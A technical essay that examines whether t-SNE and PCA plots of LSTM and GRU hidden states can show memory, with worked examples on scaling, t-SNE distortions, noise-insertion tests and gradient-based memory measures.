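t-SNE can still recover an order if the distances between points reflect it. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied it to images of 20 objects, each photographed from 72 equally spaced angles, and the images of many objects formed closed loops. When an object looked similar from the front and the back, t-SNE bent the loop to bring those views together. Similarly, if the network's state during the silence at the end of an utterance resembles its state during the silence at the beginning, t-SNE will tend to bend the state trajectory to place the two silences together, although they are seconds apart.

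### Choices that change the picture

In a t-SNE map of one utterance, a frame's nearest neighbours are often the frames just before and after it. If the state moved in a straight line at a steady speed, a perplexity of 30 would put about 95% of the neighbour probability within 15 frames (150 milliseconds) on either side. In a map of 500 utterances, the nearest neighbours of a frame in the middle of an "s" may be "s" frames from other recordings. The map then tends to group frames by sound, and the path of a single utterance may jump between groups even though the network is the same.

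The basic algorithm compares every pair of frames. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered this infeasible for many more than 10,000 points, or about 14 such utterances. Faster versions have since removed this limit. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) maps the gene activity of about two million biological cells.

**Perplexity.** Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as typical perplexities and considered t-SNE fairly robust to the choice. Kobak and Berens found that perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 gave similar maps of 23,822 cells, but that 238, or 1% of the number of points, pulled related groups together at the expense of fine detail. For large datasets, they combine a perplexity of 30 with one equal to 1% of the number of points. For an utterance of 700 frames, 1% is only 7, so their method reduces to a perplexity of 30 alone.

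*Shape-aware stochastic neighbor embedding for robust data visualisations* recommends much larger perplexities and found that low ones preserve the ranking of distances poorly. For its own variant of t-SNE, it set the perplexity to about 90% of the number of points, which would be 630 for the same utterance. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) give the maximum as $n-1$ and prove that a map cannot always show how strongly the original data cluster. Since published advice ranges from 30 to 630 for this utterance, it makes sense to plot both networks at several perplexities and check whether the contrast between them persists.

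A 512-unit LSTM and a 512-unit GRU need separate t-SNE maps, even though their state vectors have the same length and fit in one table. The numbering of units is arbitrary in each network, so the distance between an LSTM state and a GRU state is meaningless. Positions and orientations can't be compared between the two maps either. A joint map is useful for states from the same layer of the same network, for example when it processes a clean and a noisy version of a sentence. Kobak and Berens describe adding new points to an existing map by placing each one at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours. This works only if the map already contains similar states.

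**Random or PCA start.** Kobak and Berens found that with a random start, the relative positions of clusters depend mostly on the starting positions. In a trajectory, this could separate two stretches of the path and join them with a long line that means little. Starting from the first two principal components makes the map repeatable and keeps more of the large-scale layout. *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1* ran t-SNE five times with a PCA start and kept the run with the lowest divergence. This is sensible for one set of states at one perplexity. A lower divergence for the LSTM's map than for the GRU's would show only that the LSTM's neighbourhoods were easier to preserve in the map.

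**Scaling the units.** Multiplying every value in every state by ten doesn't change the map, because the widths $\sigma_i$ grow by the same factor. The LSTM's larger range is therefore harmless if all its cells share it, but if only a few cells are large, they dominate the distances. One cell that changes by 10 adds as much to the squared distance as 100 units that each change by 1, so an LSTM map may show the movements of only a few cells. Rescaling every unit to the same variance prevents this, but, as when each row of a heat map has its own scale, noise in nearly idle cells then counts as much as large movements in other cells. This noise can make a path look rough. I would not trust a difference between the LSTM and the GRU that appears under only one kind of scaling.

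### The paths in the speech experiment

Tang and colleagues plotted the state at every frame of an utterance, with one path for each of the four layers of each network. The LSTM paths were much smoother than the GRU paths, which became smoother in higher layers. The LSTM paths showed no clear trend across layers.

They attributed the difference to how much past information each new state keeps. They argued that new input to an LSTM is "largely averaged out by the past memory", so the state changes gradually, while a GRU quickly adopts new input, so its state changes drastically. They inferred from the trend across layers that a GRU's lower layers can respond to new input while its higher layers retain past information. They compared this to the human brain, in which they said low-level features change abruptly and high-level information evolves gradually.

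The equations of both designs allow this kind of averaging, because a GRU unit with a high $z$ also takes in little of each new candidate. Which network averages more depends on the gate values each one learned, and the paper does not show those values alongside the paths.

The trend across layers is also hard to reconcile with the noise experiment in the same paper. Tang and colleagues concluded from that experiment that both designs have longer memory in higher layers. If smoothness tracked memory, the LSTM paths should have become smoother too.

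The paper doesn't give the perplexity, the starting layout or the number of steps. It also doesn't identify the utterance or specify whether each path has its own map and whether the units were rescaled. These omissions make the figure hard to reproduce, even with the same two networks. Tang and colleagues judged by eye that one path is smoother, without a numerical measure or a second utterance. When discussing a later figure, they remark that "only the topological relations are important" in t-SNE, which would make it risky to draw conclusions from the shape of a line.

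### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method that finds the directions in which the states vary most and draws the first two. If the columns of $V$ are those two directions and $\bar{s}$ is the average state, the position of frame $t$ is

$$y_t = V^\top(s_t - \bar{s}).$$

The same formula applies to every frame, so a researcher can draw a new utterance on the same axes without moving the old one. It also guarantees that no step looks longer than it really was:

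$$\lVert y_{t+1}-y_t\rVert \le \lVert s_{t+1}-s_t\rVert$$

A jump in a PCA plot is therefore a jump in the state itself. A smooth stretch is less informative, because the state may be moving in directions that the plot leaves out. The plot captures a share $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_i\lambda_i$ of the variance. For the seven-unit codes described earlier, whose eigenvalues are all equal, any such plot captures only 29%.

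In *An empirical study of neural networks for trend detection in time series* (2019), an ungated network with five units processed three noisy series, one rising, one falling and one without a trend. Plotted on a shared pair of axes, its state moved left for the rising series, right for the falling one, and stayed near zero for the third. These directions are comparable because all three paths use the same projection. Left and right would have had no common meaning across three separate t-SNE maps.

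PCA is poor at preserving close neighbours. On 15,500 simulated points in 15 groups, Kobak and Berens found that t-SNE with default settings kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept almost none. PCA better preserved the ranking of all distances, with a correlation of 0.85 between original and plotted distances, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE. PCA is therefore the better first plot for seeing how far the state moves, and t-SNE is more useful for finding frames with similar states. LSTM cells with large values can dominate PCA as well, so the advice on scaling applies to both methods.

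### Multiway Multislice PHATE

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed for recurrent networks. Each point in its plots represents one unit at one time step and one stage of training, based on a vector of that unit's values across many input sequences. A network with 20 units therefore has 20 points for each time step, whereas a state trajectory would have one.

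The method (MM-PHATE for short) first standardises each unit's values across the sequences. It then builds a graph that links units at the same time step and training stage according to how similarly they respond, and links each unit to itself at other steps and stages. A random walk over the graph gives the probabilities of reaching the other points from each point, and the map places points with similar probabilities close together. Unlike t-SNE, the method takes into account which points belong to the same unit and the same moment, although the links don't depend on which moments are consecutive.

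Xie and colleagues tested it on a 20-unit LSTM that used recordings from monkeys' brains to classify the direction in which the animals were reaching. They measured how many of each point's five nearest neighbours survived in the map, among units at the same moment and among time steps of the same unit:

| Method | Units at the same moment | Time steps of the same unit |
|---|---|---|
| MM-PHATE | 62% | 79% |
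| t-SNE | 44% | 69% |
| PCA | 42% | 71% |
| Locally linear embedding | 29% | 81% |

Placing the points at random would preserve about 26% of the neighbours in the first column, because each unit has only 19 possible neighbours. MM-PHATE is clearly better in that column, but slightly behind locally linear embedding, another neighbour-based method, in the second. The test somewhat favours MM-PHATE, because the score counts neighbours within the same two groupings that MM-PHATE uses to build its graph.

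More usefully, Xie and colleagues checked their reading of the map by other means. In the map, the units at early time steps kept spreading out late in training. Using decoders trained on the state, they found that this spreading added no information about the reaching direction, and that the state held more of this information at later time steps. The map also suggested that some units distinguished between time steps much more than others. Networks built from only the more selective units classified the movements much better than networks built from the rest. The two groups had 12 and 8 units, so a comparison with random groups of the same sizes would help separate the effects of selectivity and size.

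The paper reports that GRUs and ungated networks show qualitative trends similar to those of LSTMs. It therefore doesn't support the idea that LSTM and GRU states look fundamentally different, but it wasn't designed to measure how long either design retains information.

### "Memory" and "event" units in a mechanics paper

Researchers still use these plots to infer what individual units do. In *Non-linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction* (2027 journal volume, first published June 2026), Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the average stress in a metal plate with a hole as the plate is stretched and sheared. The task requires memory because metal that has deformed permanently responds differently to the next load. Each simulation had 101 time steps in four segments, and the loading direction changed at around steps 25, 50 and 75.

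Guevara Garban and colleagues averaged the 64 hidden-state values over all 3,000 test simulations and plotted the result with PCA, t-SNE and a heat map. The first two principal components captured about 88% of the variance. The PCA plot had four clusters, one for each segment, and its main direction seemed to follow the accumulated loading. In the heat map, some units stayed active throughout and others responded briefly to changes of direction. They suggested that the network had specialised into "memory" and "event" neurons.

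The averaging makes this hard to judge. The loads were random and equally likely to push or pull, so a unit that sits at 0.8 for one direction of loading and −0.8 for the other would average to within about 0.015 of zero over 3,000 simulations. It would look inactive in the heat map even though it carries useful information. A unit that holds the same value in every simulation would look like a persistent memory but carry no information about the load. The clear bands at the changes of direction also depend on every simulation changing direction at the same steps.

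Guevara Garban and colleagues did not silence any units or train a decoder to recover the accumulated plastic deformation from them. In the main text, they note that most units behave unlike the variables engineers normally use to describe a material's history, and that their results don't characterise what the state contains. They are less cautious in the heat map's caption, where they write that persistent units "encode accumulated plastic state". They also trained a 64-unit GRU, which had a similar prediction error (1.31% against 1.19% for the LSTM), but plotted only the LSTM.

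A second set of plots avoids the averaging problem by following a single simulation with eight segments, twice as many as in training. The PCA path forms eight arcs, and the few points outside them are the first one to four steps after each change of direction, when the metal responds almost elastically before it starts to deform permanently again. The interpretation is much easier to check because each unusual part of the path corresponds to a known physical event in the same simulation.

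## Why a smooth t-SNE path does not measure memory

A smooth path does imply a long memory in one simple case. Suppose a unit has a constant retention factor $f$, its inputs are unpredictable, and no other unit affects it. The correlation between its value now and its value $k$ frames later is $f^k$, which is also the share of a stored value that survives for $k$ frames. So the longer such a unit retains information, the more gradually it changes. Tang and colleagues in effect extended this reasoning from one isolated unit to 512 connected ones, and from the state itself to a t-SNE picture of it, but each extension can fail.

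### A jagged path with memory and a smooth path without it

A delay line is a row of units in which each unit passes its value to the next one at every frame. With 50 units and an input $x_t$, the state is

$$s_t = (x_t, x_{t-1}, \ldots, x_{t-49}),$$

so the network holds the last 50 inputs exactly. If the inputs are independent random numbers with variance $v$, every slot receives an unrelated value at each frame. The squared distance between consecutive states is then $50 \times 2v = 100v$ on average. Two states from hundreds of frames apart also differ by $100v$ on average. The state therefore moves about as far in one frame as it does in several hundred, and its path is extremely jagged.

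The roughness of the path reflects how quickly the input changes and does not depend on the length of the delay line, which sets the memory span. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the squared distance between consecutive states is $1-\rho$ times the squared distance between unrelated states, whether the line has 5 slots or 500.

Both GRUs and LSTMs can approximate a delay line with all their retention factors at zero. A GRU needs $z = 0$ and $r = 1$, an LSTM needs $f = 0$ and $i = o = 1$, and the inputs to tanh must be small enough to stay in the nearly straight part of its curve. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* analyses linear networks of this kind and finds that the amount of past input they can store grows with the number of neurons.

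*Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) defines memory capacity as the sum, over all delays, of how well a trained readout can recover the input from that many frames ago. *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) cites a proof that a linear network with random inputs has a capacity equal to its number of units, as long as its state varies in every direction. So two such networks of the same size have the same capacity, even if the state of one drifts slowly and the state of the other jumps about.

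The opposite case is a state that never changes. Its path is a single point, which is perfectly smooth but contains no information about the input. A state that drifts steadily in one direction because of its biases also has a smooth path, but one that reveals at most how much time has passed. A slowly changing input can also produce a smooth path, as noted earlier.

### How the scale of the units changes the picture

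Suppose a layer has 512 independent units with bell-shaped distributions, 10 slow and 502 fast. Each slow unit has a correlation of 0.98 from one frame to the next and a standard deviation of 5. Each fast unit has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Anything the layer retains for more than a few frames must be in the slow units.

For two frames that are far apart in time, a unit with standard deviation $s$ adds $2s^2$ to the squared distance on average. The slow units together add

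$$10 \times 2 \times 5^2 = 500,$$

and the fast units add $502 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 251$. The 251 has little effect on the layout, because an amount that is the same for every distant pair cannot make one pair closer than another. What matters is how much the contribution varies from pair to pair. For a single fast unit this variation has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}\,s^2 \approx 0.71$, and for all 502 it is $0.71 \times \sqrt{502} \approx 16$. The slow units' 500 easily exceeds this random scatter of 16, so frames with similar slow states end up close together on the map.

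Dividing every unit by its own standard deviation gives each a variance of 1. The slow units then add only 20, while the scatter from the fast units rises to about 63. The large-scale layout becomes mostly chance, and the slow units practically disappear from it. However, the layer still contains exactly the same information, because anyone who knows the standard deviations can undo the division.

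With the original values, a frame is closer to the frame 10 steps later than to a randomly chosen distant frame about 99% of the time. Standardising the values lowers this to just under 60%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

This matters for comparing LSTMs with GRUs because their update equations give slow units very different scales. Take an LSTM with its input gates fully open and a GRU with the same constant retention factors, and feed both the same candidates, which flip at random between −1 and +1. The updates are

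$$c_t = f c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t = f h_{t-1} + (1-f)\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

so $h_t = (1-f)\,c_t$ at every frame. Each LSTM cell is an exact multiple of the corresponding GRU unit, 50 times as large for $f = 0.98$ and twice as large for $f = 0.5$. With 10 slow and 502 fast units, this gives:

| | LSTM cells | GRU units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a slow unit | 5.0 | 0.10 |
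| Standard deviation of a fast unit | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Squared distance added by the slow units | 505 | 0.2 |
| Scatter from the fast units | 71 | 18 |

These LSTM and GRU layers hold the same information for the same length of time. In a t-SNE map of the raw values, the LSTM's path looks much smoother because the slow units largely determine its shape, while they have no visible effect on the GRU's path. Standardising the units makes the two maps identical.

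Real networks are more complicated. Their gates change over time, and the histograms from the speech experiment show many GRU units near −1 or +1. But the comparison would still fail even if all 512 units switched between −1 and +1. Their variances would then be equal, as they are after standardising. Ten slow units would add 20 to the squared distance, while the contribution from the other units would vary with a standard deviation of about 45.

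The LSTM histograms, with most values near zero and a few very large ones, look more like the layer with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. It is unknown whether the large cells in that LSTM were also the slow ones. If they were, scale alone could explain much of the difference between the two sets of paths.

### Differences that t-SNE discards

Bergam and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the possible t-SNE maps. The constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the neighbour probability formula by the same factor, which cancels.

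For any dataset with clear clusters, it is possible to build an "impostor" whose clusters barely separate but which t-SNE draws in exactly the same way. In a test with gene activity data from 2,638 cells, the two maps were practically indistinguishable, although the distances before t-SNE showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

The proof of the cancellation covers every set of points, including the frames of a state trajectory. The consequences for smoothness are a short inference from that result. Suppose a single unit rises by 1 at each of 100 steps. Now add one extra unit for each of the 101 frames, active only in that frame, with a height that adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance between any two frames. Consecutive states are now about 1,000 apart, and the first and last about 1,005 apart. Each step is 99.5% as long as the distance between the two ends, yet t-SNE can draw the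 same smooth curve as before. A GRU layer of 512 units could hold these states if they were all shrunk by the same factor to fit between -1 and 1, which wouldn't change the map.

The extra units in this example are a delay line carrying a single pulse. Without the rising unit, the network's states are all equally far apart, and each one records exactly how many frames ago the pulse arrived. A network whose state never changes records nothing, but its states are also equally far apart, because every distance is zero. From the same starting positions, t-SNE therefore gives the two networks the same map.

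If PCA comes before t-SNE, the cancellation is no longer exact. In tests on simulated data, Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for datasets whose clusters differed greatly in strength. They also point out that ignoring a constant can be useful, because noise spread over many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This helps when looking for clusters, but it discards some of the information needed to tell whether the state moves gradually.

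### Near-identical states and extreme ones

They also proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from two datasets whose distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In their demonstration, they started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced maps that looked completely different.

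State trajectories can come close to this. In the standardised layer of 512 units, the squared distances between distant frames average 1,024 and typically vary by only about 6%. Small differences between two recordings, or between two copies of a network, might therefore produce paths with quite different shapes. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Bergam and colleagues chose the changes deliberately, and ordinary noise may be less harmful.

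A single badly placed point can also distort a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE clearly separated 400 points drawn from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. Adding one point at the overall average destroyed the separation, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, points are often closer to the average than to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them together.

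A table of network states can easily contain such points. If a layer's units vary around zero, the starting state of zeros is near the average, and so are any rows of zeros that a program adds to make utterances equally long. In the delay line with random inputs, the squared distance between a state of zeros and a typical state is $50v$, compared with $100v$ between two typical states. Rows of zeros are therefore worth removing before running t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues did not test network states, so how much difference this makes in practice is an open question.

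They also proved that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is. If the map has many points and the points other than the outlier span at least one unit, the gap around the outlier is at most about 3.3 times the width of the other points, however far it lies from them in the original data. In practice the gap was usually below 0.2 times that width. When 50 fraudulent card transactions were plotted with 5,000 normal ones, t-SNE mixed the two groups, while PCA separated most of the fraudulent transactions from the normal ones.

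A brief but very large movement of the state can therefore look minor in a t-SNE plot of a trajectory. If a click in the recording moves the state a hundred times further than it normally travels and the state returns at the next frame, t-SNE will draw the excursion as a short detour. The theorem covers only a single distant point. In an excursion of 20 frames, those frames would be each other's neighbours and might form a small group of their own, still at a misleading distance. So t-SNE is a poor tool for judging how strongly noise disturbs a network.

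### Gradual movement that looks like a jump

t-SNE can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, tested this by moving one extra point through the data while keeping the rest of the map fixed. The data were 500 points from two overlapping groups, and the extra point moved in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. At around 47–48% of the way, a tiny movement in the data made the point leap across the map from one group to the other.

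The extra point jumps because of the shape of the t-SNE objective. Near the midpoint, the mismatch is low at two separate positions on the map, and a small change in the data determines which position has the lower mismatch. When the perplexity was too small, there were many such positions, and the point moved unevenly and tended to get stuck, although its steps in the data were all the same size. A larger perplexity usually reduced the jumping.

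A hidden state that passes gradually from one speech sound to another is much like Liu and colleagues' extra point, although they did not test recurrent networks. A long line on the map may mean that the state jumped, or that it gradually crossed a boundary where t-SNE had to place it on one side or the other.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), compared several methods on 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue that developed over 120 days. PHATE, on which MM-PHATE builds, showed development as a continuous path, while t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and didn't show the continuity. Someone with only the t-SNE map might have concluded that the cells change in sudden steps.

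Tang and colleagues remark that only topological relations matter in t-SNE, which is another reason not to judge smoothness from the map. Topological relations stay the same under stretching and bending, such as whether a path is in one piece or forms a loop. A gentle arc and a zigzag between the same two ends are topologically the same. They differ in the length and direction of their steps, which are geometric properties.

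The remark may even overstate what t-SNE preserves. Liu and colleagues applied t-SNE to 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a smooth sheet rolled up in three dimensions, at a perplexity of 150, and the map showed two disconnected pieces. So t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve topology either, and a gap in a plotted path doesn't prove that there is a gap in the hidden states.

### Common misreadings and unstable maps

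Researchers in other fields also often read too much into the shape of a plot. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. About half gave meaning to regions or directions of the plot, and about two thirds compared clusters. Researchers often interpreted the distance between clusters on plots that don't preserve such distances, and they commonly didn't report settings such as the perplexity.

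In one of the papers, researchers used a nonlinear method to reduce images of mouse brain activity to two dimensions, then compared the average distance from the centre in that plane between experimental conditions. Cashman and colleagues object that the method may have distorted those distances. The same objection would apply to measuring the step lengths of an LSTM path and a GRU path on their t-SNE maps. This would replace a judgement by eye with a number, but all the distortions of the map would still affect that number.

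The 71 papers are a small sample, and most of them used PCA, so they can't show how often researchers misread t-SNE in particular. It may be more relevant that researchers most often used these plots to confirm something they already expected. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using the plots to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. It is reasonable to hypothesize from the speech experiment's figure that LSTM states change more gradually than GRU states, but the hypothesis still needs a test that doesn't depend on the figure.

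Patterns that recur across t-SNE runs with different random starts may still not reflect real structure. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP, a close relative of t-SNE, up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On a set of points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On points from a single bell-shaped cloud, almost every run showed the same dense and sparse areas, although the cloud has no such structure, because the maps were reproducing random irregularities in that sample.

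One remedy for unstable maps is to align many runs and place each point at its median position. For maps that are stable but wrong, the remedy starts by adding a little random noise to the data or leaving out some of the points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns without much effect on standard measures of map quality.

But the median is a bad choice for judging smoothness, because it removes movements that differ between runs and so could make a jagged path look smoother than it is in any single run. When comparing LSTM and GRU paths, it is better to keep the runs separate and check whether the difference appears in nearly all of them. The experiments used only UMAP, so the numbers may not carry over to t-SNE, though Bergam and colleagues found that the two methods share several weaknesses.

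### Checking whether the path is really smooth

It makes sense to begin without a map, by computing how far the state moves in the full 512-dimensional space. If unit $i$ has variance $s_i^2$ and its correlation with itself $k$ frames later (its autocorrelation) is $\rho_i(k)$, the average squared distance between states $k$ frames apart is

$$2\sum_i s_i^2\,\big(1-\rho_i(k)\big).$$

Dividing the value for $k = 1$ by the value for frames far apart gives a relative step length. It is close to 0 for a state that changes gradually and about 1 for a state that moves as far in one frame as it does over many. In the layer with 10 slow and 502 fast units, it is 0.18 with the original values and 0.49 after standardising, so it still depends on scale. The autocorrelations are 0.98 for the slow units and 0.5 for the fast ones in both cases. Plotting their distribution for each network is probably the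 fairest single comparison of how gradually the two states change. It still doesn't measure memory, because every unit of the delay line with random inputs has an autocorrelation of zero even though the line stores past inputs.

If the LSTM's state turns out not to change more gradually in the full space, the smoother path on the map needs no explanation in terms of memory. If it does, several other checks help to identify the reason:

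1. Draw each path with raw and with standardised units. If the contrast between the designs disappears after standardising, a few large LSTM cells probably produced it.
2. Repeat the maps with at least five random starts and with perplexities from about 10 to several hundred, and again after adding a little noise to the states. Use several utterances, because one may be unusually steady.
3. Compute the same measures for the input, since neighbouring inputs in the speech experiment share four of their five frames. A unit that simply averages the five frames would have an autocorrelation of 0.8 even if the frames were independent and the unit had no memory at all. A retention factor of 0.8 would produce the same figure.
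4. Run an untrained LSTM and an untrained GRU on the same audio, to see whether the LSTM's path is already smoother before training.

When a path is jagged on the map but the state moves gradually in the full space, the jaggedness may come from how t-SNE calculates neighbour probabilities or from how it places the points on the plane. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these two steps and uses labelled data to measure how much of each point's neighbour probability goes to points with the same label. If the probabilities don't reflect the labels, no arrangement of the points will show the groups. If the groups are missing even though the probabilities reflect the labels, the problem is in the placement.

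Their measure adapts easily to trajectories by replacing "same label" with "within five frames". If most of a frame's neighbour weight goes to frames close to it in time, but the path still jumps across the map, the jumps come from how t-SNE placed the points. If most of the weight goes to frames from other moments, the states at those moments are similar according to t-SNE's weights, and the jumps may only mean that the speaker repeated a sound.

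## Measuring how far back the state remembers

One direct test of memory is to change an early input and see how long the change affects the state. Tang and colleagues inserted a segment of noise into an utterance and plotted how much each unit's value changed, frame by frame. The difference lasted almost until the end of the utterance in some LSTM cells, even in the final layer, but only a few frames in the GRU. They took this as confirmation that a GRU remembers less than an LSTM, which they had already inferred from the t-SNE paths.

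### How long the noise should last

If nothing else interferes, the decay formula gives the number of frames until a change shrinks to 1% of its initial size:

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln f}$$

This is about 228 frames (2.3 seconds) at a retention factor of 0.98, 44 frames at 0.9 and 7 frames at 0.5. The results would fit an LSTM with some cells at 0.98 or above and a GRU with most units near 0.5. Both designs can learn either value, so the calculation doesn't explain why these two networks differed.

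The overlapping input windows still contain some noise for two frames after the segment ends, so some of the GRU's few frames may not reflect memory.

Anyone repeating the test also has to align the two recordings, because inserting 20 frames of noise delays the later speech by 20 frames. Without alignment, frame 100 would fall on different sounds in the two versions, and the difference between their states would persist even in a network without memory. The GRU's difference disappeared quickly, so Tang and colleagues probably aligned the frames.

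### A shared colour scale can create the result

A GRU unit can change by at most 2, from −1 to +1, while an LSTM cell can change by 10 or more. Suppose both have a retention factor of 0.9 and the plot shows differences of 0.1 or less as white. A change of 10 in the LSTM then stays visible for 44 frames and a change of 1 in the GRU for 22, although both fade at the same rate.

The distortion can be much larger. Take the artificial pair from the discussion of t-SNE, in which every LSTM cell is an exact multiple of a GRU unit, with 10 slow units (retention factor 0.98) and 502 fast ones (0.5). Let the noise change every candidate by 1 for a single frame, and let the plot show only differences above 0.05:

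| | Initial change | Frames until it is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow LSTM cells | 1 | 148 |
| Fast LSTM cells | 1 | 4 |
| Slow GRU units | 0.02 | never visible |
| Fast GRU units | 0.5 | 3 |

The plot would show a change that lasts a second and a half in a few LSTM cells but only a few frames in the GRU, even though the two layers hold the same information for the same length of time. Tang and colleagues reported a very similar result. They mention no rescaling for their plot, so scale could account for some of their result.

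Dividing each unit's difference by that unit's typical difference between two unrelated frames works better than giving each network its own colour scale, which would still leave the slow GRU units 25 times fainter than the fast ones. The researcher can then report, for every unit, how many frames pass before the difference falls below a fixed share of its peak.

A single piece of noise is also an odd probe, because it may push the gates to values they never take during speech. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* describes a more general test. A character-level LSTM processed the same text twice, once after its original context and once after a random context from elsewhere in the corpus. How long a unit's values differ between the two runs shows how long that unit depends on the earlier text. The test used 77 sentences and 25 random contexts, so the result depends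 much less on one unusual input.

### Noise in the state and errors in the output

Tang and colleagues concluded from the states that the GRU is more robust than the LSTM in noisy conditions. They report error rates only for the standard test recordings, and none for noisy speech.

A lasting change in an LSTM cell doesn't necessarily cause errors. The output gate may be closed, or the later layers may give the cell little weight. A cell could even help by recording that the room is noisy. Comparing the two networks' word error rates on test recordings with added noise would show whether lasting changes cause errors in these networks.

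*Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an artificial task, in which a network has to reproduce symbols after a long delay. The delay contained only zeros during training. When random noise replaced the zeros at test time, an ordinary GRU's accuracy dropped from 27.81% to about 10%, and the accuracy of a modified GRU that can skip updates dropped from 85.31% to 48.56%. The paper suggests that the ordinary GRU had used the empty delay as a timing cue. The result shows that a GRU's design doesn't by itself make it robust to noise, but it doesn't rank GRUs against LSTMs, and copying symbols is very different from recognising speech.

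### Which earlier letters affect a prediction

Noise insertion shows what stays in the state. A researcher can find out which earlier inputs the network actually uses by computing the gradient of an output with respect to each one. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in that input would change the output.

*Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) applied this to an autocomplete task. The network reads Wikipedia text one character at a time and predicts the whole word that the current character belongs to. At the space before a word, it has to guess from the earlier text alone. For each prediction, Madsen coloured each earlier character by the size of the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to that character.

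The GRU and the LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units, had nearly equal accuracies of 52.01% and 51.40%. The test set had roughly 5 million characters, so the choice of test text is unlikely to explain the difference, but a second training run might reverse it. The GRU had fewer recurrent weights, 4.3 million compared with the LSTM's 5.8 million.

The two networks used context differently. The GRU predicted the second occurrence of "grammar" in a passage after one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four. Both networks suggested "learning" from its first two letters, but the GRU gave it a higher probability and had a stronger connection to the earlier word "advanced". With only the first letter of "schools" known, the LSTM's suggestions were far from correct, even though its gradients reached back over almost the entire sentence. Madsen concluded that this LSTM was capable of long-term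 memorization but not of "long-term contextual understanding".

A plot of accuracy against the number of letters already seen in a word is more persuasive than a few examples, which could be cherry-picked. The GRU did better when it had seen few letters and had to rely on earlier words, and the LSTM did better once it had seen more of the word. These differences nearly cancel out, so they are hard to see in the overall accuracies.

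This is the opposite of the usual view that the LSTM has the longer memory. Madsen warns that the finding probably depends heavily on the training settings and the application, and may not hold for other datasets.

Madsen accepts plots of single cells as a way to identify a particular feature, but not as evidence about memory in general, and therefore preferred gradients. An earlier paper had used such plots to argue that the Nested LSTM, a variant whose memory cell is itself a small LSTM, has better long-term memory. In the autocomplete test, the Nested LSTM had the lowest accuracy of the three networks (47.10%) and barely used the earlier text when predicting "learning".

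### Gradients of the state

A gradient can also stop at the state instead of going on to the output. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, computed how each component of the state depends on each component of the word read $\tau$ steps earlier, and averaged over the text:

$$\bar{G}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial e_{t-\tau}}$$

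Here $s_t$ is the state, $e_{t-\tau}$ is the vector that represents the earlier word, and $N$ is the number of positions. Singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into independent directions. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how strongly the best-preserved property of a word still affects the state. The ratio of $\sigma_1$ to the sum of all the singular values shows how selective the memory has become. In an LSTM with 256 cells, the influence of a word dropped sharply over about five words, but a trace remained after more than 20.

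In *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq later compared networks on the Penn Treebank. They first rescaled the word vectors so that every direction had the same variance, since otherwise a property could seem important merely because of its scale. After this rescaling, a word's influence faded slightly more slowly in the GRU than in the LSTM. The GRU's $\sigma_1$ lay between the values for the LSTM's cell state and hidden state, so whether it was larger or smaller than the LSTM's depended on which of those two vectors was used.

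The GRU's memory also became selective more slowly, keeping a wider range of properties of older words. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the LSTM is more selective because it has separate gates for forgetting and writing. They trained three networks of each type and analysed the one from each type with the lowest perplexity (103.8 on the test set for the LSTM and 108.2 for the GRU). The difference in decay was small, and they show repeated runs only for the LSTM.

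Averaging the matrices before decomposing them can hide a strong memory. If a word raises a cell's value in half of its contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the effects average to zero and the method detects no memory.

They also checked state gradients on artificial sequences where they knew how long each symbol mattered. A network had to hold a symbol for 16 steps and then predict it 15 times in a row. The symbol's influence on the LSTM's state first fell, then rose again as the time to use it approached, and was small after 32 steps. A decoder trained on the same states could identify the symbol until the last repetition, after which its accuracy fell to just above chance. The two methods agreed, and the rise shows that influence does not always fade steadily.

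### Recent measurements of memory span

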